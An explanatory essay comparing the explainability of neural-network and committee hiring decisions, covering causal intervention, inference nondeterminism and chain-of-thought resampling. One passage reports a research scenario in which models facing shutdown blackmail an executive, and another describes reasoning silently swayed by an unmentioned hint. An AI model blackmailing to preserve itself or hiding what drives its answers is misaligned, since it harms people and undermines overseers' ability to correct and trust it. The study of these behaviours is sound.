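# Replay, Ablation and Causal Intervention: Are Neural Networks Easier to Explain than Organizations?

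## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights using data, so no programmer sets them by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the internal parts of such a network produce its output. Researchers typically run the network on some input, change one internal part, run it again and compare the results. People also want explanations of the decisions organizations make, but nobody can rerun a board meeting with one part changed. This is a reason to think networks are easier to explain than organizations, even though board members speak English and a network's weights are only numbers. How far that claim holds depends on what the experiments measure and what counts as an explanation.

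A woman applies for a job and gets no interview. In one version, the company gives her application to a language model (a neural network that continues text) with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", and the model outputs "no". In the other, a hiring committee of four discusses the same application for ten minutes and turns her down. She asks why. The company's log of the model's run contains the application, the instruction and the answer. Its engineers know how they set the system up, but not what in her application led to the "no". The committee's minutes contain only the result, and its members remember the discussion differently. In both versions, she can't get the reason from the records or from anyone involved.

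### Watching and intervening

Suppose the company's engineers start by reviewing a thousand past refusals and find an internal part of the model whose activation, the number it computes while processing an input, is high in nearly all of them. The engineers can't tell from these records whether that part pushes the model towards "no" or only responds to something common in weak applications, such as short work histories, that leads to "no" through other parts of the model.

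*Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the standard example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference, in which $X$ can stand for the reading and $Y$ for the storm. $P(Y \mid X=x)$, the chance of a storm given an observed reading of $x$, differs from $P(Y)$. But $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$, the chance of a storm when somebody sets the reading to $x$, equals $P(Y)$, because setting the needle cuts its connection to the pressure.

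An intervention, in this literature, is a "surgical" change of that kind. Woodward puts four conditions on an intervention on $X$ that is supposed to reveal an effect on $Y$:

- It fixes the value of $X$ by itself, overriding the usual causes of $X$.
- It does not reach $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects $Y$ by such a route either.
- It leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from those on the path that runs through $X$.

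A placebo effect breaks the rule against bypasses because handing out pills can help patients recover regardless of what the pills contain. A manager who told the committee to disregard the two-year gap in the applicant's CV would break it too. The instruction would take the gap out of the discussion, but it would also show the members that the manager was watching, which could affect their decision.

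Intervening on a neural network comes close to the textbook definition of an intervention. Pearl describes each variable in a system by an equation, $X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)$, where $Pa_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes and $U_i$ for everything the model leaves out. To intervene is to replace one variable's equation with $X_i = x_i$ and leave the others unchanged. An engineer can do this to a running network by overwriting one activation and letting the rest of the computation proceed. Later activations that depend on the overwritten one then change, even though their equations stay the same. To measure only the direct effect, the engineer has to freeze those later activations as well, which is a different experiment and can give a different answer.

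Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply this view of causation to language models and use it to criticize probing, a popular alternative. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can detect from the activations that an applicant has a gap in her CV, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations that carry it and see whether the answer changes.

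### One applicant, one outcome

The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the trouble with single cases its usual name. Take a unit $u$, which is his word for whatever a cause acts on, and two conditions, a treatment $t$ and a control $c$. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome if the unit gets the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome if it gets the control. The effect of $t$ on $u$ is then

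$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

In the committee's case, the unit $u$ is its hearing of this one case. Let $t$ be the CV with the gap, $c$ the same CV without it, and let $Y$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an interview. If the difference is 1, the committee refused her an interview because of the gap. But the committee saw only one CV. Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference is that nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Nobody can observe the test score that child would have had after spending that year on the old programme.

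By this definition, an effect is also always relative to some alternative. The claim "The gap caused the refusal" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative to the gap, such as continuous employment or a gap with a good explanation. Similarly, an engineer who overwrites an activation has to choose a replacement value, and the measured effect depends on that value.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One, which he calls the scientific solution, relies on assumptions of sameness. When he flicks a light switch, he thinks he knows both values, light on and light off, because he assumes that the room would have stayed dark had he done nothing (temporal stability) and that leaving the switch off first did not change how the room responds afterwards (causal transience). If the light has been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason, he no longer has grounds for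 that belief. Another version assumes that two units are alike, so that one can get the treatment and the other the control. Holland says careful work can make such assumptions plausible but never certain.

The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on an individual unit. Researchers assign many units to $t$ or $c$ at random and estimate $T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$. Holland notes that if effects vary a lot from unit to unit, $T$ may be irrelevant to the particular unit someone cares about, however carefully researchers estimate it.

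A network looks like an unusually good candidate for the scientific solution. Its weights stay the same between runs, and an ordinary run leaves no trace in them, whereas a committee that heard the same case twice would remember the first hearing. The network therefore seems to satisfy both stability and transience.

### What tends to happen and what happened

The applicant wants a single-case explanation of why this decision came out as it did. A general explanation would tell her what tends to produce refusals. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Philip Dawid (2014) calls these two problems "causes of effects" and "effects of causes", and observes that legal cases about blame concern the causes of effects. Holland chose to measure only the effects of causes, where he thought statistics had more to offer.

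Good evidence about a cause's general effects does not settle whether it made the difference in a single case. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) proves that even the best possible data on the effects of causes, together with some strong assumptions, can only narrow the "probability of causation" in one instance to a range. Suppose a huge randomized experiment finds that committees refuse 60% of CVs with a gap and 40% of otherwise identical CVs without one. The experiment shows each CV to a committee in only one form, so it cannot reveal how many applicants would be refused either way. At one extreme, everyone refused without the gap would also be refused with it, so the gap made the difference for 20 of every 60 applicants refused with a gap, or one third. At the other extreme, everyone refused without the gap would be accepted with it, which is odd but consistent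 with the data, and the gap made the difference for all 60. For an applicant refused with a gap, the chance that the gap made the difference is therefore somewhere between one third and certainty, and a bigger experiment would not narrow that range.

With the model, an engineer can fill in the gap, leave the rest of the application unchanged, and run the model again. If "no" turns into "yes", the gap made the difference in her case, and there is no interval around that result. This contrast with organizations gives the claim about networks most of its appeal.

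Pearl's ranking of causal questions is another way to describe the same contrast. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the three levels as seeing, doing and imagining: what a symptom tells us about a disease, whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and what would have happened had somebody acted differently. The applicant's question is a counterfactual, so it is at the third level. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), answering such a question for an individual case requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms. Nobody has such a model of a committee, but a network's weights and the code that runs them amount to one, although in a form that hardly anyone can read. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah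 compares the parameters to a compiled computer program, which a person has to reverse engineer to understand.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. That list starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some positions to others. As Millière and Buckner describe it, a head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of other tokens, scales and normalizes the results into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. For example, a head working at the word "experience" might bring in the dates from three lines earlier.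 A block of neurons in the same layer then processes each position separately. Heads and neurons add their results to the stream without erasing what was there, so information can bypass any single component.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Only two of those scores matter for the applicant, and researchers usually track the difference between them, called the logit difference. Suppose it is 2.0 in favour of "no" and drops to 0.5 when an engineer replaces the output of one head. The answer is still "no", but the change removed three quarters of the margin. The replacement might be zero or an average (an ablation), or the same head's activation from a run on another applicant's CV (activation patching).

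### The argument in six premises

These pieces fit together into an argument:

1. Engineers can run a network's decision again from the same start.
2. Nobody can do this with an organization's decision.
3. Engineers can change any part of a network while holding the rest as it was.
4. The resulting difference shows what the part did in the original decision.
5. Organizations allow no comparable experiments.
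6. Whoever knows what each part did can explain the decision.

Therefore networks' decisions are easier to explain than organizations' decisions.

Premises 1 and 3, the claims about what engineers can do to a network, look the safest. Premise 4 is different because it draws a conclusion about the original run from an altered one. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to be careful with that inference. He defines the effect of changing $X$ from $x$ to $x'$ only relative to background circumstances $B$, as $Y_{do\,x,\,B} - Y_{do\,x',\,B}$, because in a nonlinear system the effect of one cause depends on the values of the others. Transformers have many nonlinear steps, so the difference a head makes to this applicant's score need not match the difference it makes to the next applicant's, and the effects of separate heads, measured one at a time, need not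 add up to the effect of changing them all together.

Millière and Buckner identify an obvious weakness in Premise 6. They point out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single gigantic mathematical function, but that this description would be useless for explaining what the model did in a specific context. A table of what several thousand components contributed to one "no" is better, but perhaps not by much. On their account, a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts, what they do, and how their organization produces the behaviour, and a table of contributions leaves out most of that.

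The conclusion also doesn't follow from the six premises, even if they are all true. They establish that networks offer one route to an explanation that organizations lack, but organizations might still offer routes of their own. An investigator can question the committee's members separately, read their emails and look up the company's hiring rules. This is easy to miss in the applicant's story, because the people and documents in her case have already failed to provide an explanation. The general conclusion requires a further assumption that experiments on parts are worth more than what testimony and documents usually provide.

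### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published the six premises as a single argument. The half about networks draws most on *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note in which Olah gives six reasons why his work is easier than a neuroscientist's, though he says he knows little about neuroscience. For example, he can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise, and he has all the connections and their strengths. Many neurons in image networks share the same weights, so there are far fewer distinct ones to study. He can also construct an input from scratch to find out what makes a neuron fire.

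The remaining two reasons on Olah's list are early versions of premises 3 and 1. The first is that switching neurons off and on is trivial in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists had only recently learned to do it with light. In Olah's examples, drawn from systems of the time, researchers had removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and had blinded a reinforcement-learning agent to one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact. The second is that everyone can study the exact same model. Any laboratory can look up neuron 447 in a certain layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 and check that it detects cars, while a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting neuron because the probe comes out or the animal dies. This reason concerns many researchers sharing one object over years, while premise 1 is narrower and concerns one decision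 that somebody wants to see again. Olah compares networks only with brains, not with organizations.

The closest published argument to the comparison with human decision-makers is probably that of Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) argues that the ambiguity of human decision-making often keeps the legal system from knowing whether anyone has discriminated, and that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if the law imposes the right requirements. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020) explains that an algorithm requires far more specificity than human decisions usually permit. Their argument differs from the claim about networks because it concerns whether somebody discriminated, which is a narrower question than why an applicant failed, and because it rests on how precisely people must specify an algorithm, not on altering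 the inside of a network.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unjustified disparity that would flag hiring decisions favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another. It applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions, and whatever the intent, so a company could use it on both its committee and its model. The result would describe how groups of applicants fare, but it would not explain why the woman got no interview.

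## Running a network's decision again

According to Premise 1, engineers can run a network's decision again from the same start. How far that is true depends on what the decision consisted of. If the model had to answer "yes" or "no" straight away, the decision was a single pass through its layers, and the model gave the answer with the higher score. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, often hundreds of words. Each token of that text takes its own pass and usually a random draw, so the decision is a long chain of steps. An AI agent adds to the chain by searching the web or querying a database. Anyone who wants to know why the model penalizes work gaps in the first place would have to rerun the training that produced its weights.

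Reproducing an agent's run and reproducing a trained model require different records. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the sources of variation in an agent's run and how to hold each one fixed. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the factors that together determine a trained model.

| What runs again | What somebody must have saved |
| --- | --- |
| One pass | The weights, the exact text the model received, the version and settings of the serving software, the type of chip and, for a bit-for-bit match, how much other work the server was doing |
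| A sampled chain | All of the above, plus the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and whatever tools, searches and databases returned |
| Training | The code, the dataset, the training settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain and the hardware, including how the machines were connected |

The company's log covers only part of the first row, and even the text may be incomplete. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the standard template for the Llama-3.2 models puts a date in front of the user's words. When their tests ran past midnight, runs that looked identical had different inputs, and this alone changed the share of diverging prompts by up to 37.6%. A date missing from the log could matter for an applicant whose last job ended in the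 spring, because her employment gap is longer in October than in June.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

The software draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities. Engineers can turn the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token. The same text should then always give the same answer, but in practice the answer often varies.

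The trouble starts because computers store a network's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, not 1253.4. The order of the additions can therefore affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0 on a computer, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. In another example from the post, adding the same eight numbers in many different orders gives 102 different totals.

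Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between two runs. A graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, and they finish in an unpredictable order, but a language model's ordinary forward pass uses no operations that depend on which core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore thinks the common explanation, that the cores' timing causes the change, is mostly wrong for language models.

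The batch does change between runs. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, divide up a long sum differently depending on how much work is in the batch. A kernel may split one sum across several cores and then add the pieces when the server is quiet, but keep the whole sum on a single core when it is busy. The rounding of the applicant's numbers therefore depends on how many other requests arrived at the same moment, though not on what those requests contain. If the engineers could recreate the entire batch, they would get the same output again, but no user sees the batch and few companies record it.

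The laboratory tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the laboratory switched to kernels that always add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

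The rounding differences behind the eighty versions of a biography are less of a concern when the answer is a single "yes" or "no". A token changes only if rounding moves the scores by more than the gap between the top two candidates. Cooper and colleagues measured both quantities. In their models, the median gap was between 4 and 19, on the same scale as the applicant's logit difference of 2.0, and about 1% of tokens had a gap under 0.1. Moving from one type of GPU to another shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. A shift of that size would almost certainly not change a one-word refusal with a margin of 2.0, but it might change one with a margin of 0.05.

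Long texts are more fragile because every token is another chance to flip. If each has a probability $p$ of flipping, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.002$, roughly the low end of what those measurements imply, a one-token answer flips 0.2% of the time and a thousand-token chain of reasoning diverges 86% of the time. After the first flip, the model is continuing a different text, and the two versions rarely converge again. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared requests run alone with the same requests run in changing batches. The paired outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, but after the first mismatch most pairs soon diverged again.

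A different chain can still end in the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used serving program, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The rate for hiring decisions may be higher or lower, depending on how many of them are close. In a close case, part of the true explanation for the refusal could be how many other people were using the server at the time.

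### The remedies and what they cost

The laboratory's remedy was to fix the order of addition, which slows the software because the kernels can no longer adapt to the batch. In a separate timing test on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel. SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, have since added deterministic modes built on the same idea. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% when the server processed a fixed set of requests. The mode also slows requests that don't need repeatable answers. When only one of eleven requests in progress needed a repeatable answer, the server's output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

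Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards. It recomputes each window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size and releases the tokens to the user if they match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the earlier tokens, substitutes the recomputed one and continues from there. Only requests marked as needing a repeatable answer are checked, so in the test with eleven requests the server still produced 911 tokens a second. Even with every request marked, the worst workload required recomputing only 11% of the tokens. A company could mark requests that involve hiring decisions and leave those for marketing copy unchecked.

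LLM-42 works only within one type of chip, which is a problem if the dispute comes up after the company has replaced its hardware. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three generations of Nvidia GPU and found that between 31% and 100% of test problems, depending on the model and the benchmark, gave a different text on at least one GPU. Their system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the additions in the network's large matrix multiplications and avoids the chips' fastest arithmetic units, whose internal rounding differs between generations. This made the outputs of those multiplications identical on all three chips. In full runs, the texts matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem differed because ReproFuse doesn't cover the attention step. With ReproFuse, a typical multiplication takes 2.4 times as long while the model is writing and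 5.6 times as long while it reads the prompt. The whole system was still 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, the previous best method for matching outputs across chips.

Of the remedies so far, Detent probably slows the model least. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already give the same bits for any batch, and that the variation arises when the server chooses between kernels. Detent fixes the few values that choice depends on, tuning them in advance for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. With the seed also fixed, sampled text from models of up to 70 billion parameters replayed bit for bit. But someone has to set this up before the decision and keep the same settings until the replay.

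An inference mode labeled "deterministic" may also fail to reproduce a run exactly. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if two requests with the same model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. Most configurations passed on Llama3.1-8B. On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category of test.

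One of those categories matters a lot for anyone who wants to look inside a past decision. A model writes one token at a time but reads existing text many tokens at once, and it adds numbers in a different order when it reads. An engineer who has the model's logged reasoning will normally feed the whole text back in and record the activations, which may differ from the original ones even though the text is the same. In 384 such comparisons, vLLM with its standard settings matched 53 times on the Llama model and 5 times on Gemma. A mismatch can be a difference in the last bit of one score, and Qin and colleagues say it need not be a bug. The replayed activations are a very close copy of the originals, which is enough for most purposes but not for near-ties. The engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs slower than SGLang's deterministic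 mode.

For a single pass, premise 1 holds if the company prepared to rerun the decision. Without that preparation, it still holds well enough if the decision wasn't close.

### What an exact replay is good for

Suppose the engineers run the application again and get the same "no", bit for bit. They now know that their records are complete, but they still don't know why the network rejected the applicant, because they only have a second copy of the event they wanted to explain.

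The replay is useful as a baseline. If the engineers fill in the gap in her CV and the answer changes to "yes", they need to be sure that it would have stayed "no" without the edit. If the server's answers sometimes change with its load, a single changed answer is weak evidence in a close case, and they would have to run both versions many times. With deterministic software, one run of each is enough. They can also record every activation during the replay, which the original log didn't include.

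All this assumes that the temperature was zero. Suppose the company left it at 1, a common setting, and that "yes" and "no" are the only likely tokens. A logit difference of 2.0 in favour of "no" then means odds of $e^2$ to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model would say "yes" to the same application in about 12% of runs. At a difference of zero, both answers would be equally likely, and no fact about the applicant's CV could explain why the model gave one rather than the other.

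Engineers can also replay the coin toss by saving the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a sampled output is a deterministic function of its inputs once the state of the random number generator is one of them. If engineers keep the seed and fill in the gap, they can defensibly treat a one-word answer as what would have happened to her. In a long chain, however, the edit soon changes a token, and from then on the saved random numbers apply to choices that never came up in the original run. Which token a given random number selects also depends on how the programmer wrote the sampler, and two samplers with exactly the same probabilities can select different tokens. The result for one seed may therefore reflect the sampler's code more than her application. Engineers can avoid this problem by estimating how the edit changes the chance of a "yes", but that takes many runs.

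### Resampling a chain of reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model reasons before answering, one chain of reasoning is not enough to support causal claims, because the model could have written many others. They keep the chain up to a chosen sentence, delete the rest, and let the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in "yes" estimates the chance of a "yes" at that point. Repeating this with the next sentence included shows how much that sentence changed the chance.

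Suppose the model's chain of thought about the applicant runs to 40 sentences. After the first ten, 45% of continuations end in an interview. The eleventh sentence says that her last job was more senior than this one, and after it only 20% do. The engineers have found a sentence that made an interview less likely, and they could not have identified its effect by reading the chain. In data from Macar and colleagues, sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a refusal 99% of the time but had a tiny causal effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the answer.

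Macar and colleagues first tried the method on a scenario in which a model with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning includes sentences about the importance of their own survival. The researchers took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. The sentences about survival had almost no effect on the outcome, even after a correction for removed sentences that reappear later in the text. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. If the same holds for hiring, the reason a model gives most emphatically may not be the one that affected its decision.

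An engineer might edit a chain by typing in a sentence such as "The gap is not a concern" and seeing whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues also tested handwritten insertions of this kind, along with sentences borrowed from other chains, and found that their effects were close to zero. When they instead sampled from the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning, that sentence sometimes removed the blackmail entirely. An engineer who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the written reasoning doesn't matter.

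Some influences never appear in the text. In a further experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, for example that a professor favours answer B. Macar and colleagues picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each one a chain of thought that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied progressively longer openings of each chain into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 endings for each opening. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, so the bias could not be traced to a single sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning".

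### The résumé experiment

The same paper contains the study closest to the applicant's case. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically male or female and stereotypically Black or white, and was otherwise the same, a design borrowed from audits that send employers fictitious applications. The researchers chose eight prompts on which the model's answer varied from run to run, with an average "yes" rate of 46%. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of reasoning, 16,000 in all, and resampled every chain once from each of its sentences.

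One continuation per sentence says very little about that sentence. The researchers got around this by grouping similar sentences from the chains about each résumé into 32 clusters, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster $C$ is the average change in the chance of a "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1 \ldots s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1 \ldots s_{i-1})\,\right].$$

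Here $s_1 \ldots s_i$ is the chain up to and including sentence $i$. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among the most common that pushed strongly towards "no". Mentioning something irrelevant to the job often hurt as well, even that the candidate spoke both English and Spanish, which a recruiter reading a single chain might take as a compliment.

The researchers then compared the chains for the Black female name with those for the white male name, the pair with the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that pushed towards "yes" tended to appear more often for the Black woman, with a weak positive correlation (0.25) between a cluster's effect and the difference in how often it appeared. A separate regression, which used the presence or absence of 16 clusters and no resampling, attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared, though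 the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The name seems to affect the decision largely by changing which sentences the model writes, but the regression can't rule out that some of those sentences merely accompany the bias.

No hiring committee could supply data like this, but it still falls short of what the applicant asked for in two ways. First, the cluster scores are averages over thousands of chains, so they describe how the model tends to treat a résumé like hers, not what happened in her chain. The engineers would have to resample her own chain intensively. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 40 sentences needs 4,000 continuations, and Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the method's main limitation. This would be practical for one disputed refusal but not for every refusal. Second, the method depends on variation,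 so the researchers chose prompts on which the model's decisions varied. If the model refuses her in 998 runs out of 1,000, almost every continuation will end in a refusal, whichever sentence it starts from, and resampling will reveal little. The engineers would have to change the application or the inside of the network instead.

### What a replay cannot bring back

The discussion so far has assumed that the decision depended only on text the company kept. But an agent might have looked up her former employer's website, found it offline, and concluded that the employer had gone out of business. If the site is back a month later, a rerun could reach a different conclusion. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a webpage or a database row unchanged, and recommend recording what each tool returned or replaying the run against a frozen copy of its environment.

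Recordings are enough for an exact replay but not for resampling, because they contain only the responses the agent received in the original run. If a resampled run searches for her published work instead, the recordings have no result for that search. The engineers then have to either run a live search, which mixes past and present, or invent a result. The more an alternative run differs from the original, the more of it they have to invent, and the problem is worse with groups of interacting agents.

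Many companies rent a model over the internet and never hold its weights. Hydari and Iqbal note that on such a managed service, fixing the seed usually can't remove variation from the provider's hardware and batching. Hatta points out that the vendor can also change the model or withdraw the service. If the provider has replaced the model by the time the applicant complains, the company can't rerun the decision. It can only put her application to the new model, much as an organization might put it to a new committee.

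### Running the training again

Replay and resampling can show that the model marks down applicants with gaps, and by how much, but not why training led it to do so. The obvious way to find out would be to run the training again, where premise 1 is much weaker.

Training can sometimes be repeated exactly. Hatta describes a method that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one by recording the random choices made during training and replaying them. But he also reports that the cost of retraining is a particular obstacle for large language models, and that bit-exact results generally don't carry over between different kinds of hardware. The most demanding openness standard he reviews requires 17 components, including the raw data, but somebody who rebuilt a model from all 17 might still not get the same weights.

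Small numerical differences can matter a lot in training. Reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the scores, usually uses one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights, and the two round numbers differently. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's training runs, this mismatch was left uncorrected and performance collapsed partway through. When the lab made the two programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly. Xin and colleagues got the same contrast with Detent. These comparisons show that rounding can sometimes decide what a model learns, but not that it usually does, because they compare single runs in a set-up with a known weak point.

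Repeating the training exactly would only produce the same weights, with the same bias against gaps. To find the cause, the engineers would have to change something, such as removing every article of recruitment advice from the data, and train again. If the new model were more lenient, the cause could be the missing articles or just a different random seed, which slightly changes the result of any run. They would therefore need several runs with the articles and several without. They could afford this with a small model, but the answer might not apply to the large one that rejected her. The company has usually trained the large model only once, so it has no second run for comparison.

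## Why an organization's decision cannot be run again

Premise 2 is that nobody can run an organization's decision again. Suppose that a month after the refusal, the company calls the four committee members back into the same room, hands them the applicant's file and asks them to decide as if they had never seen it. Few people would accept the result as a replay, for several reasons. Money and preparation could deal with only some of these.

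The company never recorded the state the committee started from. It could have kept, at little expense, the file exactly as the members saw it, the applications they had read just before hers and a recording of the discussion. But the starting state also includes what four people knew, assumed and felt when they sat down. Nobody can copy a person's state of mind the way an engineer can copy a model's weights. Future technology may make this possible, but an investigator today cannot do it.

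The members also remember the first hearing and how they voted, and they may want to look consistent. The company could wait for them to forget, but they would learn other things in the meantime. It could ask four new people, but that would show how a different committee decides. The problem is worse when people know how a decision turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave readers a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how the war ended thought that ending had been more likely than readers who weren't told. In a second experiment, readers who knew the outcome still gave inflated estimates when asked to answer as if they didn't. Spending more money would not solve this problem as long as the same people decide.

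Circumstances also change. After a hiring decision, for example, somebody else may have the job by now, or the department may have lost its budget. For a small decision made on paper, the company can mostly get around this if it spends the money, by reusing the old files and pretending that the job is still open. It can't do the same for a merger, which depended on interest rates and on what competitors were doing at the time.

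Finally, the decision may have changed the organization. *Strategy Experiments in Nonexperimental Settings*, an article on business strategy, calls an action repeatable if taking it again would have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, and if trying it once does not change what other actions would lead to. Showing different versions of a product to different customers usually meets this standard. Coca-Cola's change to its main drink's formula and Facebook's change of name to Meta did not. Going back to the old formula or name would not restore the earlier situation, because customers and competitors have already reacted.

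Changes inside the organization can be harder to see. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as history-dependent, with routines that adapt to experience. If a committee turns down one applicant because of a gap, a member may cite her case when the committee discusses the next applicant. Lamberg, Vaara and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence*, studied two episodes at Nokia and found that even decisions that people expected but nobody made had large consequences for the company's strategy.

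This last obstacle is one of principle, although its size varies. Refusing one applicant among hundreds has little lasting effect, while dismissing a chief executive has a large one. *Strategy Experiments in Nonexperimental Settings* points out that drug trials avoid the problem by fixing the number of patients in advance and not looking at the results until the data are in, so that one patient's treatment doesn't affect the next patient's. But an organization would have to plan this before the first decision, and the applicant asks her question afterwards.

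Premise 2 is therefore true of exact replays, although part of the contrast with networks comes from what companies choose to record.

### Getting more out of one event

Armies rarely fight battles and airlines rarely have fatal crashes, yet both have to learn from such events. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organizations do this by experiencing the event more richly and by simulating experience they did not have.

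Experiencing an event more richly means collecting more details, more interpretations and more views of what would have counted as a good result. An investigator of the refusal could ask each committee member separately what they noticed in the file, what they wanted from the new employee and when they made up their mind. A ten-minute hearing can yield dozens of observations this way. They can show a lot about how the committee came to refuse, but because they all come from the same hearing, they don't show what it would have done with a different CV.

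The "or fewer" in the title refers to events that almost happened. March and colleagues observe that when a basketball team wins by one point, experts treat the result as one draw from a range of possible results, and learn almost as much about the losing team as about the winner. Airlines can likewise use narrowly avoided collisions to learn about crashes they have not had. But a near miss supports two opposite lessons: that flying is dangerous, because the planes came close to colliding, and that the safety system works, because the pilot avoided the collision.

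Organizations often find near misses reassuring. A news story from Georgetown University reports a warning from a team of risk analysts that near misses "may masquerade as success" and make airlines complacent. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines learn from the kinds of near miss that have caused accidents before, such as ice on the wings, but pay less attention to kinds that have not, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should be standing still. The hiring committee has near misses too. If it interviewed three earlier applicants with gaps, each by a single vote, an investigator might conclude that gaps nearly kept people from getting interviews, while the members might cite the same three cases as proof that gaps don't matter to them.

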